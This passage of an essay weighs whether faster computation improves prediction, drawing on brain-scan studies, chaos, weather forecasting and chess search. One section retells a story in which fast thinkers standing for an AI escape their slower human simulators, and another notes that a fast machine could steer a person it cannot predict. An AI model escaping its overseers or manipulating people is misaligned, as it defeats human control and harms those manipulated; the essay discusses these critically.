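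1 + *a* log<sub>2</sub> *a* + (1 − *a*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *a*) bits.

A forecast that is right 50 per cent of the time supplies zero bits of information, and one that is always right supplies one bit. At 60 per cent accuracy, a forecast supplies 1 − 0.971, or about 0.03 bits, which is about 3 per cent of what one would need to be certain.

| Recording | What the classifier told apart | Lead before the reported decision | Accuracy | Bits per forecast |
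|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon and colleagues, scanner | Left press or right press | Up to 7 seconds | 55–60% | 0.007–0.03 |
| Bode and colleagues, stronger scanner | Left press or right press | About 1.5 seconds | 57% | 0.014 |
| Fried and colleagues, 256 neurons | Coming decision or earlier activity | 0.7 seconds | Over 80% | About 0.28 |
| Fried and colleagues, 512 neurons | Coming decision or earlier activity | 0.5 seconds | Nearly 90% | About 0.5 |

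Weak hints can add up if they are independent. A machine that took a majority vote among 65 independent readings, each right 60 per cent of the time, would be right about 95 per cent of the time. But successive scans of one brain before one decision are not independent, since much of what is in the second picture was already in the first. By comparison, a program that guesses the next arrow key correctly 70 per cent of the time gains 0.12 bits per press, four times as much as the scanner at its best, and needs only a keyboard. (Its players make many quick presses in a row, which gives it far more to work with.)

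One classifier extracted the 0.03 bits, so the scans contained at least that much information about the decision, and a better program might find more.

### Random drift as an alternative explanation

It is tempting to read the early activity as a decision that the brain has already made and not yet announced. Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed a different explanation of the readiness potential in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (2012). In their model, a person's tendency to move, *x*, wanders up and down, and the movement starts when *x* crosses a threshold. In each short interval Δ*t*, it changes by

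Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *c*ξ√Δ*t*.

Here *I* is a weak, steady urge to move, which the participant has because he agreed to move at some point. The term *kx* is a leak that pulls *x* back down. The last term is noise, where ξ is a new random number at every step and *c* sets the strength of the noise. Without noise, *x* would settle at *I*/*k*, below the threshold, and the participant would never move. The noise eventually pushes *x* over the threshold.

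Suppose a researcher lines up many such crossings and averages *x* over the period before each one. Because *x* changes gradually, it has usually been climbing for a while before it crosses the threshold. The average is therefore a smooth ramp that looks like the readiness potential, even though the movement was not yet determined when the ramp began. Schurger and his colleagues tested this by interrupting people who were waiting to move with a click that told them to press at once. The fastest responses tended to follow a drift in voltage like the readiness potential, as one would expect if *x* happened to be close to the threshold when the click came.

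On this account, a forecaster who sees that *x* is high knows that a movement has become more likely. But he doesn't know the next values of the noise, and *x* sometimes falls back. More computing would give him the odds sooner without making them more accurate. Better recordings might make them more accurate, if what the model treats as noise comes from measurable activity.

The model is about when people move, while Soon and colleagues' scans are about which button they press, but a similar drift could produce a slight lean to the left or right several seconds ahead. Bode and colleagues found that patterns in the frontopolar cortex became more alike and more informative as the decision approached, which they compare to gradual diffusion towards a threshold.

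### How late a person can still stop

In the Max Planck Society's statement on the 2008 experiment, *Unconscious decisions in the brain*, the researchers said they did not yet know whether a person could still reverse a decision that these brain areas had prepared. One of them, John-Dylan Haynes, later tested this for the readiness potential with other colleagues. In *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015) set up what they call a duel between a person and a computer. The player scored by pressing a pedal while a light was green. The computer monitored the electrical activity of the player's brain and tried to turn the light red before the press. When the light turned red, the player had to hold still. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes three phases. In the first, the stop signals came at random while the researchers gathered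 recordings to train the computer. In the second, the computer used its predictions to time the signals. In the third, the players knew it was predicting them and tried to be unpredictable.

Players could still cancel a movement after the readiness potential had begun if the stop signal came more than about 200 ms before the movement. If it came later, they started to move anyway. *Probing for Intentions* cites another estimate of this cutoff, about 130 ms. A person can therefore still falsify a prediction made from brain activity half a second before the movement, but a prediction made in the last fifth of a second is close to certain.

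Speed would help a lot here. A mind that thinks a million times faster than a person would have more than two days of thinking time in the 200 ms before the hand moves. It would still need a reliable detector. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* warns that the point of no return probably varies from one movement to the next, and that it may be impossible to tell in a single case whether it has passed.

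A late change of mind may also be predictable. In the *There Is No Free Won't* experiment, people who could freely choose to respond at once or hold back tended to choose according to how prepared their motor system already was when the instruction came.

More recent work has extended the lead time in animals and narrowed the range of human decisions to which the early signals apply. In *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* (2022), Mitelut, Zhang and colleagues could predict the animals' movements several seconds ahead from activity across the cortex. Uri Maoz and colleagues (2019) asked people to choose between two charities. In some rounds the choice affected how much money each charity got, and in others both got the same amount regardless. The readiness potential appeared before the choices that made no difference but was absent, or nearly so,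 before those that did. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, a 2021 review, discusses the same contrast. If it holds up, the readiness potential is least useful for the decisions that a forecaster would most want to predict. People usually have reasons for those decisions, and someone who knows the reasons can often predict the choice without recording brain activity.

### A copy of the brain that runs faster

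The strongest form of the speed argument replaces these faint signals with a whole brain emulation, like the ones Bostrom imagines. Suppose engineers copy a man's brain this way and run the copy at a thousand times his speed. The copy goes through ten seconds of his life in ten milliseconds. The machine can then use the copy's actions to determine what the man will do for the rest of the ten seconds.

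For this to work, the machine needs four things:

1. a correct model of how his neurons, and everything that affects them, behave;
2. the exact state of his brain at the start;
3. the sights, sounds and other inputs that he is about to receive;
4. errors that stay small as the copy runs.

The first two are far out of reach of the experiments above. Each point in Soon and colleagues' scans was a cube three millimetres across, which in the cortex holds something like a million neurons. Fried and colleagues could follow individual neurons, but only 37 at a time, out of nearly 100 billion. These limits come from present instruments, and a defender of the argument may fairly assume better ones.

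The third is harder to assume away, because the inputs come from outside the brain. Say the man has just sat down opposite a friend. The copy can live through the next ten seconds in ten milliseconds, but the friend hasn't spoken yet, so the machine has to invent something for the copy to hear. If it invents a question about football and the friend asks about the man's mother, the copy's answer doesn't predict the man's. Copying the friend too would help, but only until something else interrupted them, such as a phone ringing or a waiter dropping a tray. Each addition to the simulation brings in more people and objects whose behaviour the machine must also know in advance.

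The machine's speed does make one way around this possible. In one second, it could run the ten-second scene a hundred times, with a different opening remark from the friend each time, and record the man's replies. If the friend then makes one of those remarks, the machine already has the reply. If he doesn't, the machine can give the copy his actual words. A question that the man needs two seconds to answer takes the copy two milliseconds, so the machine would have a prediction, in the full sense, almost two seconds before the man answers.

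The advantage grows with the time the person spends thinking. If a man takes a week to consider a job offer, a copy of his brain running a thousand times faster can reach its answer in about ten minutes, provided the answer depends only on what he already knows. If he discusses the offer with his wife during that week, predicting his decision also requires predicting what she will say. The faster copy therefore works best when a person deliberates alone using information he already has, and worst when he is with other people.

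### Chaos in neurons and brains

The fourth requirement fails if the brain is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), a review written mainly by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, collects the evidence at every scale from molecules to societies. It reports that uncertainty about the state doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds in a small network of guinea-pig neurons, and every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in a human brain during an epileptic seizure.

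If the machine measures the starting state to one part in a million, twenty doublings of the error leave its prediction no better than a guess. This takes six to ten seconds at the seizure's rate and a tenth to a fifth of a second at the guinea-pig network's rate. Measuring a thousand times more precisely allows ten more doublings, which adds three to five seconds in the first case and at most a tenth of a second in the second. Running the copy a thousand times faster does not extend the prediction, because the error doubles with each interval of simulated time, however fast the computer runs.

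As AI Impacts makes clear, it is uncertain how far these rates apply to a healthy brain at work. Researchers can recognize chaos in a seizure because brain activity becomes simpler than usual. For normal brain activity, some studies of scalp recordings found signs of chaos, but others showed that certain kinds of noise look much the same. Single neurons can fire chaotically or regularly and can switch between the two, and connecting them can create or remove chaos.

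In two of the review's examples, how predictable the brain's activity is depends on the input. When a light flashes fewer than nine times a second, the retina responds to every flash in the same way. Above nine flashes a second, only every other response is the same, above twelve only every fourth, and above fifteen the response is chaotic. In rabbits, activity in the part of the brain that handles smells is normally chaotic and unpredictable, but it becomes quite predictable when the animal meets a smell it has learned, falling into a regular rhythm that differs for each smell.

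It is not known whether small uncertainties in the brain affect behaviour. A computer chip stops them at the level of the bit by treating every voltage as either 0 or 1. If some level in the brain did the same, for instance by averaging over its molecules, random motion below that level would not affect what a person does. Heninger and Johnson think an unbroken chain of chaos is likely for at least some important part of the brain in some circumstances, but they say it is hard to show. Their conclusion that no one can completely predict a human brain is believable if "completely" covers every spike of every neuron, but their evidence doesn't establish how soon errors would affect something like the next word the man says.

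In a companion essay, *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson add that chaos would make the copy harder to build. Engineers would like to replace each neuron with a simple equation. If the neuron is itself chaotic in a complicated way, no simple equation will do, and they may have to model its proteins or even its atoms. The extra detail would also slow the copy down, because each second of life would take more computing. A reader of the essay objects that a random-number generator could do whatever useful work chaos does in the brain. The objection is reasonable if the aim is a machine as able as a human being, but it doesn't help with prediction, because a copy with random numbers in place of the man's own noise might share his abilities and character and still give his friend a different answer.

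### Forecasts that need no copy

The same reader grants that chaos prevents anyone from forecasting a particular person's exact thoughts hours or days ahead, and adds that this "would be a crazy thing to expect anyway". Most useful forecasts are much coarser. A man who has caught the 8:10 train every working day for six years will probably catch it tomorrow, and we can predict that without knowing the state of his neurons. AI Impacts also says it is clearly false that human behavior is unpredictable in every respect.

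Goals make people predictable because people correct for disturbances, reducing their effects, whereas chaos amplifies them. Suppose a woman has to be at the airport by two. If her usual road is closed, she takes another, and if her taxi doesn't come, she calls a second one. A forecaster may be nearly certain that she'll be at the airport at two without knowing which road she'll be on at one.

This is a good reply to the objection that chaos makes people unpredictable. But it does little to support the claim that a faster machine would predict better, because the forecasts that remain possible despite chaos are ones a neighbour could make. Knowing more about the person would improve them, as would a model trained on records of many people's choices, and neither requires a mind faster than a human's.

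Another reader points out that people manage chaotic systems by acting on them as well as by predicting them. A skilled pinball player, for example, keeps the ball where she can still control it. According to AI Impacts, this works only if corrections arrive faster than the errors grow. If errors in someone's behavior doubled every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, a human manipulator, who takes about a quarter of a second to react, could barely keep up. A machine that reacts in a millisecond could make hundreds of corrections in that time. So speed may help a machine steer a person it cannot predict. The machine would have to stay in contact, though, and one reader suggests that a retreat in the countryside would be enough to remove its influence.

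### A person who knows the forecast

Even a perfect copy in a world without chaos can fail to predict a person's decision if the person learns the prediction beforehand. The philosopher Michael Scriven described this problem in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), and philosophers now call it the paradox of predictability. Imagine someone whose strongest wish is to prove the forecaster wrong. If he is told that he will press the left button, he presses the right one, and vice versa. Even a forecaster who knows every law of nature and every fact about him cannot announce a true forecast.

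The argument applies to machines as well as people and doesn't depend on free will. A lamp could be wired to contradict any forecast it receives, turning on when the forecast is "off" and off when it is "on". The lamp's behavior is perfectly regular, and anyone who keeps the forecast from the lamp can predict what it will do. The paradox rules out a correct forecast that reaches a system built to contradict it, but not one kept sealed until after the button press.

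Scriven also wanted to rule out secret forecasts. He supposed that the defiant person has the same data and powers of calculation as the forecaster, and so can work out the forecast and do the opposite. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that this assumes both of them have time to finish. To predict the defiant person, the forecaster has to work through that person's calculation, which includes working through the forecaster's. Each needs more time than the other, so they cannot both finish. By their reasoning, a machine that calculates far faster than its subject can complete a forecast that the subject cannot duplicate, and the subject can then defy it only if somebody reveals it.

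He also has to hear the forecast early enough to cancel the movement. If the results of the pedal experiment carry over, that means at least about 200 ms before he moves.

Some forecasts come true even after they are announced. Most people told that they'll brush their teeth tonight will still brush them. When the forecast is a number, there is often a value that stays correct after everyone has heard it, as the economist Herbert Simon showed for election forecasts in 1954. Suppose that when a pollster announces that *x* per cent will vote for a candidate, some supporters stay at home and 60 − 0.5*x* per cent vote for the candidate. If the pollster announces 50 per cent, only 35 per cent do, but if the pollster announces 40 per cent, 40 per cent do. The man with two buttons has no option between them, so there is no such value for a forecaster to announce to him.

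### Predicting a decision faster than the decider makes it

The physicist Seth Lloyd used a related argument about computation in *A Turing Test for Free Will* (2012). He asks whether a general method could find any decision-maker's decision in less time than the decision-maker needs.

Suppose a program could read a full description of any decider and always name the decision in fewer steps than the decider takes. We could then build a decider that runs this program on its own description and does the opposite of what the program predicts. The program would be wrong about this decider, so no such program can exist. Lloyd concludes that any general method of predicting decisions must sometimes take longer than the deciding itself. In such cases, the forecaster has to go through the same reasoning as the decider, step by step. People, too, generally have to finish deciding before they know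 what they will decide, and Lloyd thinks this is where the impression of free will comes from, even if the brain is entirely deterministic.

The result is about all possible deciders taken together, so it doesn't rule out shortcuts for predicting particular ones. For example, anyone who has a thermometer and knows a thermostat's setting can predict when it will turn on the heating. Human choices have to be examined case by case to find out whether they are more like the thermostat's or more like the contrary program's.

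Lloyd also counts steps rather than seconds in his argument. If a person's decision has no shortcut, a copy of that person must take every step the person takes, but a copy running a thousand times faster will finish first. The proof reaches its contradiction by assuming that the decider can run the forecasting program on itself, and no human could run a program that does ten seconds of a brain's work in ten milliseconds. So a fast enough copy could reach the decision before the person did, as long as it had the same information and its errors had not yet grown large enough to change the answer.

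## Weather forecasting: how far ahead more computing sees

Weather forecasters predict the atmosphere much as someone with a copy of a person's brain would predict that person. They measure the atmosphere's current state, enter the measurements into a simulation, and run it faster than the weather unfolds. They also know the laws that govern moving air, whereas nobody has equally good laws for a working brain. Their computers have become vastly faster since the 1950s, and they can check each forecast against the actual weather within days. Few other fields have such a long record of how extra computing power affects prediction.

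### A day per decade

A physical weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid. It calculates the wind, pressure, temperature and moisture at each point a few minutes ahead, then repeats the calculation from the new values. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) describes the model that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) ran at the time. Its grid points were 16 kilometres apart and its steps ten minutes long, so a ten-day forecast took 1,440 steps. The centre also ran 50 coarser forecasts from slightly different starting states to estimate how far the weather might stray from the main forecast. It ran the full set twice a day, which took about two and a half hours each time.

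Weather forecasting requires fast computation because a forecast is useless if it arrives after the day it covers. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites an estimate that solving even the earliest numerical models by hand would have required 204,800 people.

Meteorologists score a forecast by correlating its predicted departures from the seasonal average with the actual departures. A correlation above 60 per cent counts as useful. On this measure, forecasts for three to ten days ahead have gained about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as good as a five-day forecast in 2005. According to ThatsMaths' *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (2020), one-week forecasts in 2020 were about as good as three-day forecasts in 1980.

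Bauer and colleagues report that computing power has grown about tenfold every five years since the 1980s, or a hundredfold per decade. Over the same period, forecasts have come to reach about one day further ahead each decade, so each extra day has come with about a hundred times more computing. At that rate, a million-fold increase in computing would come with three extra days.

Temperature forecasts in the United States have followed the same pattern. The national weather agency's computing power grew nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. The average error of its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 degrees in 2017. Thompson and colleagues find that each tenfold increase in computing went with an improvement of a third of a degree, so a million-fold increase would go with an improvement of two degrees. The trend has to flatten eventually,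 since at that rate nine more tenfold increases would bring the error to zero.

More computing extends forecasts only slowly, partly because of the grid. Halving the distance between grid points in all three dimensions takes about eight times as much computing. By that rule, a machine a million times faster could reduce the 9-kilometre spacing that ECMWF adopted in 2016 to about 90 metres. But no network of instruments measures the whole atmosphere every 90 metres. In 2015 the models already had about half a billion grid points and took in only about ten million observations a day.

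### Separating the computers from the measurements

In Thompson and colleagues' data, computing power accounts for 73 to 94 per cent of the variation in forecast accuracy. That probably overstates its contribution. Satellites, physical knowledge and mathematical methods all improved over the same decades, and anything that rose steadily from the 1970s onwards would correlate well with accuracy. Bauer and colleagues say it is difficult to separate the contributions because each advance helps the others. For example, a more accurate model can use more of the satellite data.

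ECMWF keeps a frozen copy of the forecasting system it used in the winter of 2006–07, at a coarser resolution, and makes forecasts with it for other years. Because the program never changes, any lasting improvement should come from better observations. *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts* (Thorpe, 2013) reports that the frozen system's score for six-day forecasts rose by about 1.5 percentage points per decade, while the score of the system in daily use rose by about 7.5. On these figures, better observations produced about a fifth of the progress. The true share may be larger, because a frozen program can't take full advantage of instruments introduced after it. The rest came from finer grids, better physics and better use of observations, and faster machines account for only some of that.

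The same computers forecast the weather in both hemispheres, but in the 1980s forecasts were clearly worse for the Southern Hemisphere, which is mostly ocean and has few weather stations. The gap closed after 1999, when forecasters had learned to make good use of satellite data. Their method searches for the starting state that best fits all the observations made over several hours. The search runs the weather model repeatedly, which takes a great deal of computing, but the purpose of that computing is to estimate the current weather.

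A failure in February 2014 shows how much forecasts depend on knowing the current weather. ECMWF's six-day forecasts for Europe went badly wrong, and Bauer and colleagues traced the error back along an atmospheric wave to the tropical East Pacific, where there were few wind measurements. When they repeated the forecast while holding that region close to the weather that had actually occurred there, the error over Europe fell by about half. The rest of the forecast ran as before, so the improvement came from better information about that region.

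### The arithmetic of a forecast horizon

A forecast horizon is how far ahead a forecast stays better than a guess from long-run averages. In a simple chaotic system, one can calculate how it depends on the quality of the measurements. Let *E*<sub>0</sub> be the error in the starting measurement and *r* the rate at which errors grow. After a time *t*, the error is

*E*(*t*) = *E*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>*rt*</sup>.

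The forecast fails at the time *T* when the error reaches *D*, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting *E*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>*rT*</sup> equal to *D* and taking logarithms gives

*T* = ln(*D*/*E*<sub>0</sub>)/*r*.

The length of the forecast depends on the logarithm of the starting error, so making that error a thousand times smaller always adds the same amount of time, ln(1,000)/*r*, however good the measurement was before. Halving the error adds ln(2)/*r*, the time an error takes to double. Each extra binary digit of information about the present therefore extends the forecast by one doubling time.

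Guinn (2020), in *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, gives the example of a number that starts at 0.5, with each new value found by squaring the last one and subtracting 1.9. The second value is −1.65, the third is about 0.82, and the series keeps moving between −2 and 2 without ever repeating. Guinn treats the number as an object's position in metres. If the measurement of the starting position is wrong by one ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom, the prediction fails after 49 steps. With a measurement a million times more accurate, it fails after 74.

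The extra 25 steps give a growth rate, *r*, of about 0.55 per step (the natural logarithm of a million, 13.8, divided by 25), so errors double about every 1.25 steps. The formula then gives the horizon for any other measurement. Guinn considers measuring to within about 10<sup>−35</sup> metres, the shortest length that is physically measurable. That is 25 factors of ten below his starting error, so it should add about 104 steps, for a total of 153. Guinn's own calculation gives 3.14 times the original horizon, or 154 steps. He finds a similar pattern for three bodies moving under one another's gravity, where the same reduction in error extends the horizon from 1,865 seconds to 10,394.

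Guinn presents these results as limits on superintelligent machines, but he varies the quality of the measurement, which speed alone does not improve. His forecaster also knows the exact rule. Applying it 49 times takes 49 multiplications and 49 subtractions, which an ordinary processor finishes in less than a microsecond. The forecast would still fail at step 49 on a processor a million times faster.

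Computing power does not appear in the formula. It can help only indirectly, by working out a better starting state from the same observations or by reducing mistakes in the model, which the formula assumes to be perfect. Forecasters have gained in both ways because their models were imperfect and they weren't using all the information in their observations. Once they have fixed both problems, more computing won't extend the horizon.

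Some forecasts don't need a good measurement. Anyone can predict that Guinn's number will be between −2 and 2 at step 1,000, just as anyone in London can predict that next July will be warmer than next January.

### Estimates of the ultimate limit

In the formula, better measurements always extend the horizon at least a little, but this may not be true of the real atmosphere. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who founded chaos theory, argued in 1969 that small-scale errors grow faster than large-scale ones. An error about a gust soon affects the forecast for a whole cloud, while an error about a storm takes days to affect the forecast for a continent.

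Suppose, using invented numbers, that an error takes four days to spread from storms to continents, two days to spread from clouds to storms, and half as long at each smaller scale. The total is 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + …, which never exceeds eight days. A forecaster who measures ever finer details gains less time with each refinement and can never forecast beyond the eighth day. Meteorologists often reserve the term "butterfly effect" for this stronger form of sensitivity, in which even the tiniest error spoils the forecast within a fixed time.

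Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the usual estimate of a two-week limit to a source earlier than Lorenz. In 1966, Jule Charney and his colleagues found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the global atmosphere, and extrapolated from that rate. Lorenz's 1969 model left out important processes, and he later accepted that it was a poor guide to the actual limit. Newer models give somewhat longer limits. Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that if forecasters cut their starting errors to a tenth, forecasts for the middle latitudes would keep their skill for about 15 days. According to *superintelligence is not omniscience*, present simulations become useless after about ten days. If both figures are right, forecasters can gain about five more days by measuring ten times better, and very little from improving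 measurements further.

### Weather models that learn from the past

Since 2022, learned weather models have overtaken physical simulations on many measures. A learned weather model is a neural network that contains no equations of motion. In training, it receives the state of the global atmosphere at one moment, predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later, and adjusts its weights to reduce the error. The training examples come from about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physical model. To forecast further ahead, the network takes its own output as the next input. A network with 24-hour steps makes a ten-day forecast in ten steps, while the 2015 ECMWF model took 1,440.

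*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that such networks beat the best physical models on a wide range of common measures, using orders of magnitude less computing. So in the best-recorded case of machine prediction, the method that does far less computing per forecast is now often more accurate. Training the network took a lot of computing, and supercomputers also had to produce the reanalysis. But once trained, the network doesn't need a faster machine to forecast more accurately than a physical model.

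The shortcut seems to work because the training data omit fine detail. Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this on Lorenz's simplified model of the atmosphere, which has 8 large, slow variables, each interacting with 32 small, fast ones. They trained twelve networks of the same design, varying only the level of detail in the data. The networks trained on every variable at every time step reproduced the butterfly effect, but their forecasts of the large variables were about seven times worse than those of the networks trained only on coarse data.

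Their explanation is that a network with coarse data learns the average effect of the small variables on the large ones. It has no small variables of its own in which errors could multiply. In the toy system, errors in the large variables grew about eight times more slowly in the coarse network than in the system itself. The network's version of the system therefore has a smaller *r* in the horizon formula.

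The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, a learned model for real weather with four separate networks that take steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each network continuously. The 24-hour network's forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days, but the one-hour network's lasted only 2.0 days, even though the one-hour network takes 24 times as many steps per forecast day. Some of the difference may simply be because every step adds a little error. The toy system makes the coarse-data explanation more convincing, because some of its networks differed only in whether their data included the small variables.

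Another test also supports this. The researchers trained networks to work out past weather from present weather. Physical equations are useless for this task because friction and mixing destroy information over time, and errors in a simulation run in reverse grow out of control almost at once. A network trained on real weather gave useful results up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. It had evidently learned to model the atmosphere as smoother and more reversible than it really is.

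Because of this smoothness, the networks have trouble with extreme weather unlike any in their training data, and their forecasts from two almost identical starting states drift apart too slowly.

That second weakness matters for a striking recent claim about the limit. Vonich and Hakim took GraphCast, a learned model with six-hour steps, and looked for better starting states for its forecasts of 2020. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed, calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, adjusted the numbers to reduce it and ran the forecast again. After many rounds, the average error at ten days had fallen by 86 per cent. For a smaller set of 61 forecasts, they adjusted the starting states to match 32 days of weather, and GraphCast's forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful for 27.5 days.

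| Estimate | How far ahead |
|---|---|
| Charney and colleagues, 1966 | About 2 weeks |
| Zhang and colleagues, starting errors ten times smaller | About 15 days |
| Two nearly identical runs of a detailed physical model | 17 days in the middle latitudes, over 20 in the tropics |
| Average of many forecasts | About 23 days |
| GraphCast, starting states chosen in hindsight | 27.5 days |

The search behind the last row needs to know the weather of the following month, so the result is not a forecast in the ordinary sense. The researchers who counted back from a button press in a brain scanner had a similar advantage. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and claim only that such starting states exist. They argue that the adjustments are physically sensible because, on average, these changes strengthen a real circulation of air in the tropics.

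But when they gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21 per cent, and the benefit peaked at four days. Much of the adjustment must have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. If GraphCast also lets small errors grow too slowly, as other learned models do, a month-long horizon may be a property of GraphCast rather than of the atmosphere. The experiment is a good reason to doubt that two weeks is a fixed limit, but forecasters can't yet predict the weather anywhere near 27 days ahead.

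### Drawing more from the same data

These networks learn to forecast from 40 years of weather records. Before they existed, experts had good reasons to think that forecasting from past weather alone was hopeless. The obvious method is to search the records for a day that closely resembles today and see what happened next, but one estimate was that finding a good enough match would require about 10<sup>30</sup> years of records. The networks need far fewer, partly because they learn general patterns instead of looking for matches, and can apply what happened in one region to another.

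This gives some support to a view that Eliezer Yudkowsky expressed in the short story "That Alien Message". The story is set in a world like ours, but with much cleverer people. In a version adapted for video, the stars begin to flicker one at a time, about once a second, and the flickers encode a picture of about four million bits. Another picture arrives every ten years. The people spend the decades in between working out what physics could have produced such images, and they predict the fifth picture almost perfectly. They eventually realise that slower, less intelligent creatures are running their universe as a simulation, and they use their far greater thinking time to escape. The people represent an AI, and the creatures represent humanity.

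The story's claim about data is stronger than it sounds. Each bit of evidence can at best halve the number of possibilities, so sixteen million bits could in principle pick out one theory from 2<sup>16,000,000</sup>. Human scientists are far less efficient than that, so better thinking could get more out of the same evidence.

But even in the story, the thinkers have to wait for the pictures. The third picture shows that the best theories had acceleration wrong, because nobody can determine acceleration from two moments in time. Suppose an object is at 0 metres in the first picture and 5 metres in the second. It will be at 10 metres in the third if its speed is constant, or at 20 if it is falling from rest. A very fast mind could work out both theories in detail, but it would need the third picture to choose between them.

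Critics object that the people in the story have a whole universe in which to build computers and do experiments, while an AI has only the hardware its owners provide. They also doubt that anyone could work out an alien's biology from a video of it touching a rock, as the people in the story do, since countless different biologies would produce the same video. A defender answers that the story is an aid to intuition about minds far faster and cleverer than ours, and that we shouldn't rely on any analogy for more than that. The story serves that purpose well enough, but we can't use it to judge how much information a real set of data contains.

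In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) criticizes "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that researchers couldn't discover how cells age just by reading the literature and thinking. They need experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years because they can't speed up a cell's metabolism. He writes that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider.

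The weather networks count against the strongest version of Kelly's argument, because they produced better forecasts from an existing archive, without a new experiment. He is more convincing about where such an archive comes from. It took four decades of daily measurements, and the networks do badly on the kinds of weather it lacks. Kelly also points out that a simulation can run faster than its subject only by leaving something out. Every weather model does this, but the learned ones forecast better partly because of what their data leave out, so an incomplete simulation doesn't necessarily predict worse.

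### Acting well in a chaotic world

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that an intelligence that knew every force and the position of every object, and could analyze them all, would see the future as clearly as the past. Heninger and Johnson answer that in a chaotic system, approximate knowledge of the present, the only kind anyone can have, doesn't give approximate knowledge of the future. They say a superintelligence might do little better than people at a task either because it is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or because it is so hard that nobody can do it well. They put forecasting chaotic systems, such as the weather, in the second group and conclude that intelligence brings diminishing returns there.

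They allow that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed, and they don't say that intelligence becomes useless. Guinn goes further and concludes that machines with vastly more computing power may be only marginally more intelligent than people, because he treats intelligence as the ability to predict and plan.

One reply is that if a chaotic world ruled out the predictions that plans need, humans would be unable to plan either. Yet they build bridges and run airlines by relying on the parts of the world they have found to be predictable. To show that a superintelligence could do little better, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all of those parts.

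The history of weather forecasting supports the reply. Around 1970, according to ThatsMaths (2020), forecasts for more than a day ahead were of doubtful use. Charney's two-week limit was already in print, but anyone who took it as proof that forecasting was nearly finished would have been wrong, because useful forecasts have since been extended by most of a week. Knowing the limit isn't enough to work out how far below it we are. Meteorologists now have a rough idea of both figures for the weather, but nobody has measured either for human behaviour.

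Critics add that control can make up for poor prediction. Skilled pinball players get very high scores even though the ball's path is hard to predict. The uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a round bumper, so by the horizon formula, a million-fold better measurement would extend the forecast by fewer than nine bounces.

Speed can make control very simple. A pendulum balanced upside down falls over at the slightest disturbance, in a direction that is very hard to predict. But if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough, the pendulum stays upright. This works without forecasts, measurements or intelligence. A slower controller would have to detect which way the pendulum was starting to fall and push back in time.

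Both examples depend on being able to reach the system and push it hard enough, and nobody can do that to a hurricane. People on hurricane coasts can still make their roofs strong enough to hold whenever a storm comes.

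## Chess and Diplomacy: playing better and predicting people

Unlike weather forecasters, who never know the exact state of the atmosphere, chess players can see the whole board. The rules never change and luck plays no part, so a chess machine can spend all its speed on looking ahead. Researchers can also use online records of hundreds of millions of games to check how well a program predicts human moves. Programs have clearly outplayed the best humans since about 2005, but the records show that strong play did not make them good at predicting people.

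### The cost of looking ahead

A chess program tries each of its legal moves, then each reply, then each answer to that reply, down to some chosen depth. Programmers count depth in half-moves, each of which is one move by one player. At that depth the program scores each position, traditionally with a formula that adds up the pieces and features such as king safety. It then works back to the current position, assuming each player always picks the move that is best for them.

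A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so a full search multiplies the work by about 35 with every half-move. A shortcut, alpha-beta search, can reduce that factor to about six. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level, then tries a second move and finds that one of the opponent's replies would win the program's queen. It can reject the second move without looking at the other replies, because that one reply already makes it worse than the first.

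If each extra half-move multiplies the number of positions by six, a search *d* half-moves deep examines about 6<sup>*d*</sup> positions. A machine that is a thousand times faster can therefore look ln(1,000)/ln(6), or about 3.9, half-moves further ahead in the same time, which is about two more moves by each player. A million-fold speed-up adds 7.7 half-moves. As with the weather, the horizon grows only logarithmically, but in chess a faster computer is enough to extend it.

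A machine could not search every chess position even if it were a million times faster than Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, puts the number of possible positions at about 10<sup>47</sup>. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second on average, so it would have needed about 10<sup>31</sup> years to examine them all. A machine a million times faster would need about 10<sup>25</sup> years.

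Although Deep Blue is the usual example of victory by brute speed, its designers' first aim was to fit as much chess knowledge as possible on each of its 480 special chips. That knowledge included rules from chess books and remedies for the known weaknesses of computer players. In *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, Hsu (1999), who designed the chips, writes that speed was "secondary", though still important, and that each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second.

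### What a doubling of speed is worth

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than another's, the expected share of the points, counting a draw as half, is

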